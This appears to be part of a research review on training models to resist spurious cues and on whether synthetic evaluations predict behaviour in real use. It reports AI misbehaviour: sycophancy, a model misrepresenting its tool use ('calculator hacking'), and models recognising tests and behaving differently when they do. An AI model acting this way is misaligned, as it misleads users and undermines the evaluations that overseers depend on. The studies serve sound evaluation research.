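Training on synthetic pictures of about 87 cues nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on real images with other cues and more than doubled Qwen's. Each test set has only about 25 real images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but gains of around 40 points on two models are too large to be noise. The same training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Adding ordinary images to the training data recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain on the other cues.

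### Looking more closely or avoiding the obvious answer

Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, but the benchmark's design allows another explanation. In every training and test image with a cue, the answer the cue suggests is wrong, so a model could do well by identifying that answer and choosing another.

Without looking at anything else in the image, a model that ruled out the tempting answer and guessed among the others would score roughly 75%, close to what the trained models achieved. This estimate assumes that about 63% of the questions had two options and the rest had four, which would explain the guessing score of 40.7%.

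On ordinary images, though, the tempting answer is usually right, so a model that always avoided it would get most of them wrong, whereas Llama still got 56.8% right. Suppose Llama avoided the tempting answer on a random share of all images, and that doing so is correct on 20% of ordinary ones, which is GPT-4o's error rate on the source benchmarks. Avoiding it on 31% of images would explain the whole loss on ordinary images, but would raise accuracy on unseen cues only to about 52%. Random avoidance can therefore explain roughly a quarter of the gain. The rest could come from looking more closely, or from avoiding the tempting answer mainly in images with something conspicuous in them.

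Pictures in which the cue is right would help separate these explanations. If a person is holding an umbrella in the rain, a model that has learned to check the weather in the picture should output "rainy", but one that has learned to avoid that answer whenever an umbrella appears should not. Both the training and test sets would need to include such pictures.

Two other results suggest that some of the gain is possible with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Qwen gained 10 points from training on the real images and lost nothing on ordinary ones. A prompt that warned the model about misleading features, and asked it to describe them before answering, raised accuracy on the real images from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen and from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o. Accuracy on ordinary images rose by 2 points for Qwen and fell by 2 for GPT-4o. A prompt like this is a useful baseline for any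 fine-tuned model.

Yang, Lee and colleagues also varied the share of cues included in a training set of fixed size, filling the rest of the set with ordinary pictures. As the share rose, accuracy on unseen cues rose and accuracy on ordinary images fell. They take this as a sign that more diverse cues help. They may well be right, but the share of training pictures in which the obvious answer is wrong also rose, so the improvement on unseen cues could have come from either change. A better experiment would keep the share of such pictures fixed and compare many pictures of a few cues with a few pictures of many cues.

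The unseen cues are also fairly similar to the trained ones. About 70% of the 124 cues belong to two categories: objects that often appear together, as when ski poles suggest skiing, and a dominant object that draws attention away from the one in the question. A random split leaves both categories in training. Leaving a whole category out of training would be a harder test.

### Training on one kind of hint

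Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of transfer in text models. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data with each of the four consistency methods (bias-augmented training, activation training, attention training and rate matching).

The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each came with one kind of cue, a suggested answer such as "I believe the answer is B", always placed before the question. The suggestion was wrong in 80% of cases. The main test used 465 new questions and six kinds of cue:

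- the trained kind
- an earlier answer that the model had supposedly given
- a distracting fact about one option
- a distracting argument for one option
- worked examples that include the test question with a wrong answer
- worked examples in which a small square marks the chosen answer, with a square next to a wrong option in the test question

The table shows harmful-cue following (how often a wrong hint overturned a right answer) in percent.

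| Training | Gemma: trained cue | Five other kinds | Llama: trained cue | Five other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| Bias-augmented | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| Activation | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| Attention | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| Rate matching | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Every method worked on the kind of cue used in training and had less effect on other kinds. Rate matching carried over best, although Gemma's preference for the letter D inflates that method's result. Averages over the new cues also hide changes in opposite directions. Bias-augmented training cut the rate at which Gemma stuck with a planted earlier answer from 79% to 39%, but it made both models more likely to fall for a distracting argument, with Llama's rate rising from 51% to 74%.

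A control experiment raises further doubt about what the cues contributed. When Gemma went through bias-augmented training without the cues, training only on its own answers and the general instruction data, its following of the trained cue still fell to 23.7%. This reduction was about two thirds as large as the full method's. On Llama, the same control slightly increased cue following.

### New wordings and new positions

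Gupta and colleagues varied wording and position independently by putting six wordings of the hint at four places in each of 400 test questions. Three wordings came from the family used in training and three were new. New wordings made little difference. When the hint came first, activation training removed 92% of harmful-cue following on Llama for the familiar wordings and 93% for the new ones. The training data contained 51 versions of the hint, which probably helped.

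Position mattered far more. The table gives the percentage by which training reduced harmful-cue following at each position, and a negative number means an increase.

| Model and training | Before the question (trained) | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, bias-augmented | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, activation | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
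| Gemma, attention | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, bias-augmented | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, activation | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, attention | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, rate matching | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

Models followed late hints more often even before training. Untrained Gemma followed 49% of harmful hints at the start of the prompt and 88% at the end. But that doesn't explain why training worked less well on late hints. Among hints that untrained Llama followed about equally often before and after the options, activation training reduced following by 82% when the hint came before the options and by 17% when it came after.

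With activation and attention training, the likely reason is that both correct how the model processes the question, and a hint at the end comes too late to affect that processing.

Putting the training hints at all four places helped. With bias-augmented training, the reduction in following hints at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma, and on Llama an increase of 21% became a reduction of 55%. Both models also followed the five other kinds of cue less often, at rates of 29.2% and 34.5% instead of 42.1%. But on Llama the reduction for hints at the start fell by about half, and Gemma's accuracy without hints dropped to 36.9%, from 45.4% before any training.

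Changing the training recipe can widen transfer, as varying positions does, so some of the narrowness in the tables comes from the recipe. The main version of bias-augmented training computed its loss over the prompt as well as the answer, so most of the training signal concerned the text of the question. Gupta and colleagues also tried a version on Gemma that computed the loss only on the answer, left out the general instruction data and used a learning rate ten times higher. It cut the following of other kinds of cue to 19.3% and removed 85% of harmful-cue following at the end of the prompt, even though every training hint came first.

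### When the hint is right

None of the four methods taught the models to tell correct hints from wrong ones. The clearest test compared the two kinds of hint on the same set of questions, all of which the model got wrong without a hint both before and after training. With bias-augmented training, Gemma went from following 62% of correct hints and 57% of wrong ones to following 6% and 5%. Across all methods and both models, the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points.

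Consistency training was almost bound to weaken the model's response to correct hints as well as wrong ones, because its target is the model's own answer without the hint. Gemma's target disagreed with the hint on 144 of the 239 training questions where the hint was correct. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using the answer key to correct those targets and drop other wrong ones. The resulting model kept more of its response to correct hints but resisted wrong hints less, so it was no more selective by their criterion.

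It is less clear how serious this fault is. The untrained models followed 58% to 66% of the correct hints on these questions and 56% to 59% of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished the two even before training. If a model can't tell which hints are right, whether it should follow them depends on how often they are right. Gemma answered about 45% of the test questions correctly by itself, so following every hint would raise its accuracy if more than 45% of them were right and lower it if fewer were. Only 20% of the training hints were right, so ignoring them was the best policy for that data, but the same policy would lower its accuracy with users who are right 80% of the time.

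Gupta and colleagues cite one study that supports the finding and another that suggests a remedy. In the first, Tang and Khanna (2026) found that similar training also made two 32-billion-parameter models agree less with users who suggested the correct answer. In the second, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on hints that were right half the time and rewarded only correct answers. Those models kept their performance when the hint was right.

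### Predictions that failed, and the heads that carry the hint

Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. They expected every method to at least halve how often Gemma followed the trained cue, but attention training fell just short. They expected bias-augmented training to transfer best on Gemma, but rate matching did. On Llama, they expected every method's effect to be at least 30 points smaller just after the options than at the start of the prompt, but the drop for rate matching was only 23 points. Both attempts to make bias-augmented training selective on Gemma also failed.

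As predicted, every method weakened the effect of correct hints in every training run on both models. The comparison on the same questions was not among the registered tests, so it is slightly weaker evidence. The researchers had already seen the effect of position on Gemma, so Llama is the fairer test of it.

The researchers then asked whether training had removed the mechanism behind cue following. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a hint to the model's answer, and this study used seven in Gemma and three in Llama. For each question on which a hint still misled a trained model, the researchers replaced the output of these heads with their output on the same prompt without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while doing the same with random heads from the same layers corrected at most 12%. The chosen heads had accounted for 82% of the errors in untrained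 Gemma and 65% in untrained Llama, so the errors that remained after training still depended largely on the same mechanism.

For activation and attention training, most of the change was in the layers before the heads. Copying the attention weights of one block of those layers into the untrained model reproduced about half to three quarters of the corrected answers, while the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. This fits the results on position. If training weakens the signal from an early hint on its way to these heads but leaves the heads working, a hint that arrives by another route can still reach them.

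Later training can also make a model follow the cue more often. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Llama's following of the trained cue rose from 4% to 19% with rate matching and from 24% to 43% with activation training. It also rose in the untrained model, from 56% to 70%, so most of the increase seems to be a general effect of the fine-tuning. Still, a builder should run the cue tests on the final model.

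### What label-flipping edits leave out

Researchers had found narrow transfer years earlier with label-flipping edits, and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. For example, the premise might be that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. A model trained on many such pairs learns to disregard numbers, so it fails when "two" becomes "three".

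This result comes from the same property that makes label-flipping edits useful. The edits break the link between the label and whatever they leave unchanged, including any real evidence. For a simple linear model, Joshi and He prove that training on edits that cover too little of the real evidence can lead to a larger error than training without edits.

To test the idea, they took the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for SNLI and sorted them by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives accuracy in percent on each type of edit.

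| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions and deletions but lowered performance on negation by 14 points. Phrase replacement, the broadest type, carried over best. Transfer was better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. For example, training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61% to 71%, although those edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples.

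Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they added types of edit one at a time. Adding more edits of the same type helped less. Above about 2,000 examples, unedited data gave better accuracy on MultiNLI than the same amount of edited data. With the full set, RoBERTa scored 70.0% after training on edited examples and 73.8% after training on unedited ones.

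The edits also strengthened a cue they should have weakened, making hypotheses with "no" or "not" even more likely to be contradictions than in the original data. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the model trained on edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for the one trained on unedited data.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had similarly found that adding edited examples to a small training set improved accuracy on other datasets, but that adding as many ordinary examples worked just as well. A builder therefore needs a control with the same number of ordinary examples, or the benefit of more data will look like a benefit of editing.

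### Distillation with generated variants

Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can learn spurious cues from its training data. Two studies from 2026 tested whether generated edits prevent this.

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, used GPT-4.1-mini to write five variants of each training example, changing features such as formality, sentence structure, capital letters and length but keeping the label the same. Their method gives more weight to examples on which the teacher's answer stays the same across the variants. The weight is exp(−D/τ), where D is the teacher's average disagreement between pairs of variants and τ is a constant. The table shows results for two kinds of student, with accuracy for MultiNLI and HANS and F1 (overlap with the correct answer) for the other datasets.

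| Student and test | Standard distillation | With variants | With variants and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa: MultiNLI (training source) | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| DeBERTa: HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| DeBERTa: SQuAD-v2 (training source) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| DeBERTa: Natural Questions | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5: MultiNLI (training source) | 81.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5: HANS | 51.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
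| Qwen2.5: SQuAD-v2 (training source) | 75.5 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5: Natural Questions | 40.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Most of the large gains come from the variants. The weights added 1.6 points on average across all tests on new datasets. DeBERTa did improve on HANS, which tests word overlap, but its score of 61% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The results for question answering are harder to interpret. Students trained with variants gained 16 to 24 points on Natural Questions and lost 19 to 27 on SQuAD-v2, the dataset they had trained on. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the variants moved the training data away from the original distribution. Another possibility is that the students stopped declining to answer. SQuAD-v2 includes many questions that the passage doesn't answer, so a student that always answers would lose points on those questions but gain on tests where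 every question has an answer. Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately would show whether this happened. If it did, the gain on Natural Questions has little to do with spurious cues.

In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) used label-flipping edits with training sets of only 16 to 256 examples. GPT-4o-mini rewrote passages to support a different answer of the same type, such as another person or date. The method kept an edit only if the teacher gave the new answer and the new passage made that answer much easier to predict than the question alone did. Each training set was half originals and half edited versions.

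After training on Natural Questions, average F1 on three other datasets rose from 53.4 to 54.5 for a T5 student and from 57.1 to 57.8 for a Qwen2.5 student. With only 16 examples, the Qwen2.5 student did slightly worse on all three. The gains were larger (2.8 and 4.3 points) on test passages where the researchers had replaced the answer with another of the same type. Those passages closely resemble the training edits, which matches the pattern Joshi and He found.

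Even the small gains may be partly due to a weak baseline. The standard students trained only on the examples the teacher was least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta had found that such examples make distillation work worse. A student trained on randomly chosen examples would be a fairer comparison.

### Why the results differ

SpuriVerse trained models on dozens of cues, while the comparison of consistency methods used one kind of hint in one position. This probably explains some of the gap in transfer. Within individual studies, training on more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI at a fixed data size, and training on hints in more positions made models less likely to follow other kinds of cue. Variety within one kind of edit seems to help less. In the distillation study, increasing the number of versions of each example from three to six raised accuracy on SNLI by 1.6 points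 but did not change accuracy on HANS.

The tasks also differ in the evidence available to the model. A SpuriVerse image shows the evidence for the right answer, so a model that stops relying on the umbrella can use the sky instead, while a model that doesn't know the answer to an exam question has nothing better than the hint. The SpuriVerse models also trained on correct answers, whereas the consistency methods used the models' own answers, which were right only 45% of the time for Gemma and 53% for Llama. Model size is a less likely explanation, since all four models have between 2 and 11 billion parameters.

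The choice of test matters at least as much. The unseen cues in SpuriVerse always mislead, so its main result reflects only how often models follow harmful cues. The same models lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary images, where the obvious answer is usually right. Correct hints also lost their influence on the text models. Both studies are therefore consistent with training that makes a model rely less on conspicuous cues in general, and they differ mainly in how far that effect spreads. SURE's results on web documents don't settle the question, because the documents were new but the kinds of edit were the same as in training.

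An experiment could settle whether training carries over by training a text model on many kinds of cue, each right about half the time, with correct answers as targets. Each run would leave out one kind of cue entirely and test the model on that kind in several positions, with right and wrong cues on the same questions. A control model would train on the same questions without cues.

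## Whether results on generated data hold in real use

A model's score on generated data may not predict how it will behave with real users, and training on such data may not improve that behaviour. Several studies provide evidence about prediction, but most of them measure search quality or misbehaviour in general rather than reliance on a spurious cue. There is very little evidence about training. SpuriVerse showed large gains on real images after training on synthetic ones, but its real images were benchmark items that GPT-4o had got wrong, not a sample of what users send. The closest thing to a test in real use is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which reports less sycophancy after training on synthetic conversations but had no control model.

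### A chatbot for students

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated and real questions for a chatbot that answers from the web pages and documents of a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, wrote 1,851 questions from 165 sources. Kucia and Gawlik also surveyed students about things they had recently needed to know, and kept 322 real questions from 89 people.

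| | Generated | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share that needed one of the top three sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No fixed source page | 0% | 49% |

One generated question asks what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester. Students wrote questions like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?"

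The last row (49%) covers 157 questions that depended on personal details or live data, or were too vague to match to a page. A generator that writes questions from documents will not produce these, so the generated test never checks whether the chatbot responds that it has no answer.

For the other 165 student questions, Kucia and Gawlik measured how often the right page was among the first five search results. Dense search compares numerical representations of the question and the page, and hybrid search adds exact keyword matching. ChromaDB and Qdrant are database programs.

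| Search system | Generated | Students | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A builder who tested only on the generated questions would choose the hybrid system, even though it takes eight times as long as the fastest one and does no better on the students' questions. Keyword matching helps with long questions full of keywords, which students rarely write.

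The three systems differ by at most three of the 165 student questions, which is too few to support Kucia and Gawlik's conclusion that the ranking of the systems reverses. It is safer to conclude that the hybrid system's lead disappears. The hybrid system's published scores on student questions match those of the ChromaDB system to three decimal places on all five measures, which is odd for two different systems and may be an error.

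The evidence for the overall drop of 29 to 37 points is much stronger. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random sets of 165 generated questions, the hybrid system never scored below 82.4%, so the size of the sets does not explain the drop. Differences in topic do not fully explain it either, since scores also fell within six of the seven largest topics that both sets covered.

Real questions can also make a system look better than it is. Returning the same five popular pages for every question would find the right page for 54.5% of the student questions and 23.3% of the generated ones. The best real search system only matched this. The comparison is slightly unfair to the search systems, because the five pages were the most popular ones in the test itself, but it shows why a builder needs a baseline for real data too.

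The student questions came from a survey, and people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Many students also contributed several questions, so the 322 questions are not independent. The gap between generated questions and those from live users could therefore be smaller or larger than the one measured here. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real queries were shorter than generated ones in a search benchmark, so the difference in length is not unique to this survey.

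### Which comparisons carry over

Generated questions can still be good enough for some decisions. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) had GPT-4o write roughly 100 questions for each of four document collections and compared them with human questions about the same collections. Two of the human sets came from people using a company's internal chatbots.

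Kendall's τ measures how well two tests agree on the order of a set of systems. It is 1 when the orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For four systems that differed in how many passages they retrieved and how strictly they filtered them, τ averaged 0.84 on the scoring measure that agreed best and 0.67 on two others. Four systems make six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that the tests agree on the order of five of the six. For five systems with different answering models, τ was much lower and sometimes negative.

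van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the style of the generated data may favour certain models. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and it was also one of the five models under test. A builder who wants to compare models should at least have a model outside the comparison write the data.

All the systems in that study scored higher on the generated questions, as they did on the university's. Models can also do worse on generated data. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five recent models for code and counted references to software packages that do not exist. Such mistakes matter because an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malware. Every model did worse on model-written prompts than on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Across the models, 4.79% and 5.44% of the packages mentioned in responses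 to two sets of model-written prompts did not exist, compared with 2.28% and 3.10% for two sets of Stack Overflow questions.

Churilov treats the forum rates as a lower bound on what users will see. This does not follow, because nobody has shown that today's requests are more like the generated prompts than like the forum questions. The models may also have trained on the forum questions and their answers, which would make those questions easier.

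A few studies report no difference between results on generated and real data, but a difference can go undetected when the real sample is small. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), models recognised contradictions between retrieved documents about equally often in 282 generated cases and 27 natural ones. The published confidence intervals for the difference extend up to 20 percentage points from zero, so the difference could be sizeable.

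### Realistic text and accurate effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that making generated data look more like real data can fail to fix it in simulated social experiments. They used a real experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, some of whom received one of 11 interventions meant to influence their views on climate change. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted how each participant would respond.

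Li and Ji measured how far people's predicted answers were from their actual answers, and how far the predicted effect of an intervention was from its actual effect. The effect is the difference in answers between people who received the intervention and people who did not. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 without a message and 64 with it. A simulation that predicts 50 and 54 gets the answers wrong by ten points but the effect right. One that predicts 60 for both groups is closer to the actual answers but predicts no effect.

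On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, about as much as those of two regressions fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But their predictions of the effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. The predicted effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the predicted answers were more realistic (rank correlation 0.10).

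Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. That prompt, which showed the model examples from similar people, raised the error in Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about climate action from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that had the model reason through a psychological theory reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but someone choosing prompts by realism would not have consistently picked it.

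Reliance on a cue is also measured as a difference between two conditions, so generated restaurant reviews could read exactly like real ones and still give a wrong estimate of how much the dish affects a model's answers. The parallel is only partial, because Li and Ji's models had to predict how people behave, whereas a cue test measures the model's own behavior and only the inputs are artificial.

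### Simulated users

Language models usually play the user in tests of whole conversations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers tended to give all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of objecting. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

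Tests of sycophancy often use a user's objection as the cue, so a sycophantic model may pass if the simulated users rarely object.

The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. But when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with the closest simulator differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. A simulated user that is not fully realistic can therefore still give a reasonable estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

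Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a test that relies on simulated users may miss cues in how those speakers write.

### Replaying real conversations

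Instead of imitating users, a developer can reuse what they wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in its GPT-5 series:

1. A program picks random user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps the conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
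2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. A grading model checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. The share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates.

The researchers forecast rates for three releases. They made two forecasts retrospectively and finished the third, for GPT-5.4, after its release but before looking at the results.

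Replay predicted whether the true rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall more often than an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing test in 7 of 13 (54%). With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16 of 27.

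Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But assuming that rates would not change should also give a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, graders found disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 responses and extremism in about 5. In the planned comparison for GPT-5.4, replay was not more accurate overall than assuming no change. It was closer to the observed rate in 11 of all 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

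The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

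OpenAI has since improved the software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the typical rate was within a factor of 1.2 of the real one. But because of the changes, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

Models are also less likely to identify replayed conversations as tests than they are conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it classified 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1% to 27% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. On these measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

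That advantage may shrink for agents, because another model has to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of its attempts in a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic. Other models produced the original traffic, so part of the difference may come from Astra itself. GPT-5.6 Sol showed such signs in 2.8% of its attempts at the same tasks.

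Replay measures misbehaviour in general but does not show which feature of a conversation led to a bad response, so it can measure reliance on a cue only if the builder also edits the conversations. It can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

Developers without private conversation logs can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When comparing two models, 64% of the forecasts correctly predicted which would do better.

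### Making synthetic audits more realistic

Replay cannot cover situations that users have not yet created, so developers also need invented ones. Petri is an auditing tool in which one model simulates the user and the tools while the model under test responds. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of making Petri's audits more realistic.

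In critique refinement, the auditing model drafts several versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, then picks the revised version that looks most like real use. The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside real coding software such as Claude Code, so its instructions and tools match those in normal use.

To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the audit would be chosen half the time. Critique refinement raised the share of audits chosen from 10% to 26% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the tested model, and from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The share stayed below 10% with Claude Opus 4.8 (7%, up from 2%) and GPT-5.5 (6%, up from 1%). On coding tasks, DISH raised the share from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only to 2% or 3%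 for the other models. Using both methods worked best on those tasks. The tested model both chose the drafts and judged the result, so some of the gain from critique refinement may reflect how that model judges realism.

Models also behaved differently in more realistic audits, which were longer, more gradual and less overt. Concerning behaviour rose in three models and fell in GPT-5.5. Both Claude models gave in more often to a sympathetic user who pushed back once. A builder who tests for sycophancy with crude prompts could therefore underestimate it.

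Making the audits more realistic also made them drift from their assigned subjects. For GPT-5.5, the score for staying on subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The same process might weaken or remove the cue in a cue test, so the builder should check that the cue is still there after any rewriting.

### Training on generated conversations

The Anthropic study began with a sample of 1 million conversations with Claude. Users asked for personal guidance in about 38,000 of them. A grading model found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of the relationship conversations and in an average of 15% of those in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

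Anthropic then identified ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and generated relationship scenarios that included them. In training, Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of the model graded them against Anthropic's principles for Claude.

The test used real conversations that users had shared as feedback and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Each model continued a partial conversation as if it had written the earlier responses. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The rate also fell across all guidance conversations, although the scenarios were only about relationships.

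This design comes close to what is needed to answer the training question, since both the cues and the test came from real use. But Opus 4.7 differed from Opus 4.6 in many other ways, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new data contributed. A version of Opus 4.7 trained without the scenarios would have served as a control. Choosing conversations on which older models had failed may also make the newer one look better by comparison. And a lower rate of sycophancy does not show whether the model still changes its answer when the user's objection is correct.

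### Estimating a rate for real use

A builder with a generated test and some real inputs can narrow the gap in four steps:

1. Compare the generated and real inputs on length, topic and the frequency of each cue. A program can count words, and a language model can label topics and cues if a person checks a sample.
2. Reweight the generated results so that each cue and topic counts as often as it does in real use.
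3. Keep a test set of real inputs, and use none of them for generating data, training or tuning. Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100. With 100 questions and a score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way, so the set would expose a 30-point drop but could not separate two similar systems.
4. Measure again after release with the same graders and definitions. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within one release than between one release and the next, so the measurements should cover more than a single week.

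Anthropic's figures can illustrate the reweighting. Suppose a builder generates 1,000 guidance conversations, half with pushback, and the model is sycophantic at the rates Anthropic found. Suppose also that users push back in 15% of real conversations. Each generated conversation's weight is its group's share of real use divided by that group's share of the test.

| | Test items | Sycophantic responses | Share of test | Share of real use | Weight |
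|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 500 | 90 | 50% | 15% | 0.3 |
| No pushback | 500 | 45 | 50% | 85% | 1.7 |

The raw score is 135 out of 1,000, or 13.5%. The reweighted score is

(90 × 0.3 + 45 × 1.7) / 1,000 = 10.4%,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either way. This is close to the 9% that Anthropic observed over all guidance conversations.

The same calculation fails for conversations about relationships. With pushback in 21% of them, it predicts a sycophancy rate of 10.9%, but Anthropic observed 25%. More frequent pushback explains only about half a percentage point of the difference. Something else about these conversations must make Claude more sycophantic, whether or not the user pushes back.

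Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each group is the same in the test as in real use. A builder can make this assumption more plausible by weighting combinations of topic and pushback, though each combination then has fewer items. Reweighting cannot make up for groups missing from the test. The generated university questions included none about the academic calendar and none without a source page, so the builder would have to write some of each.

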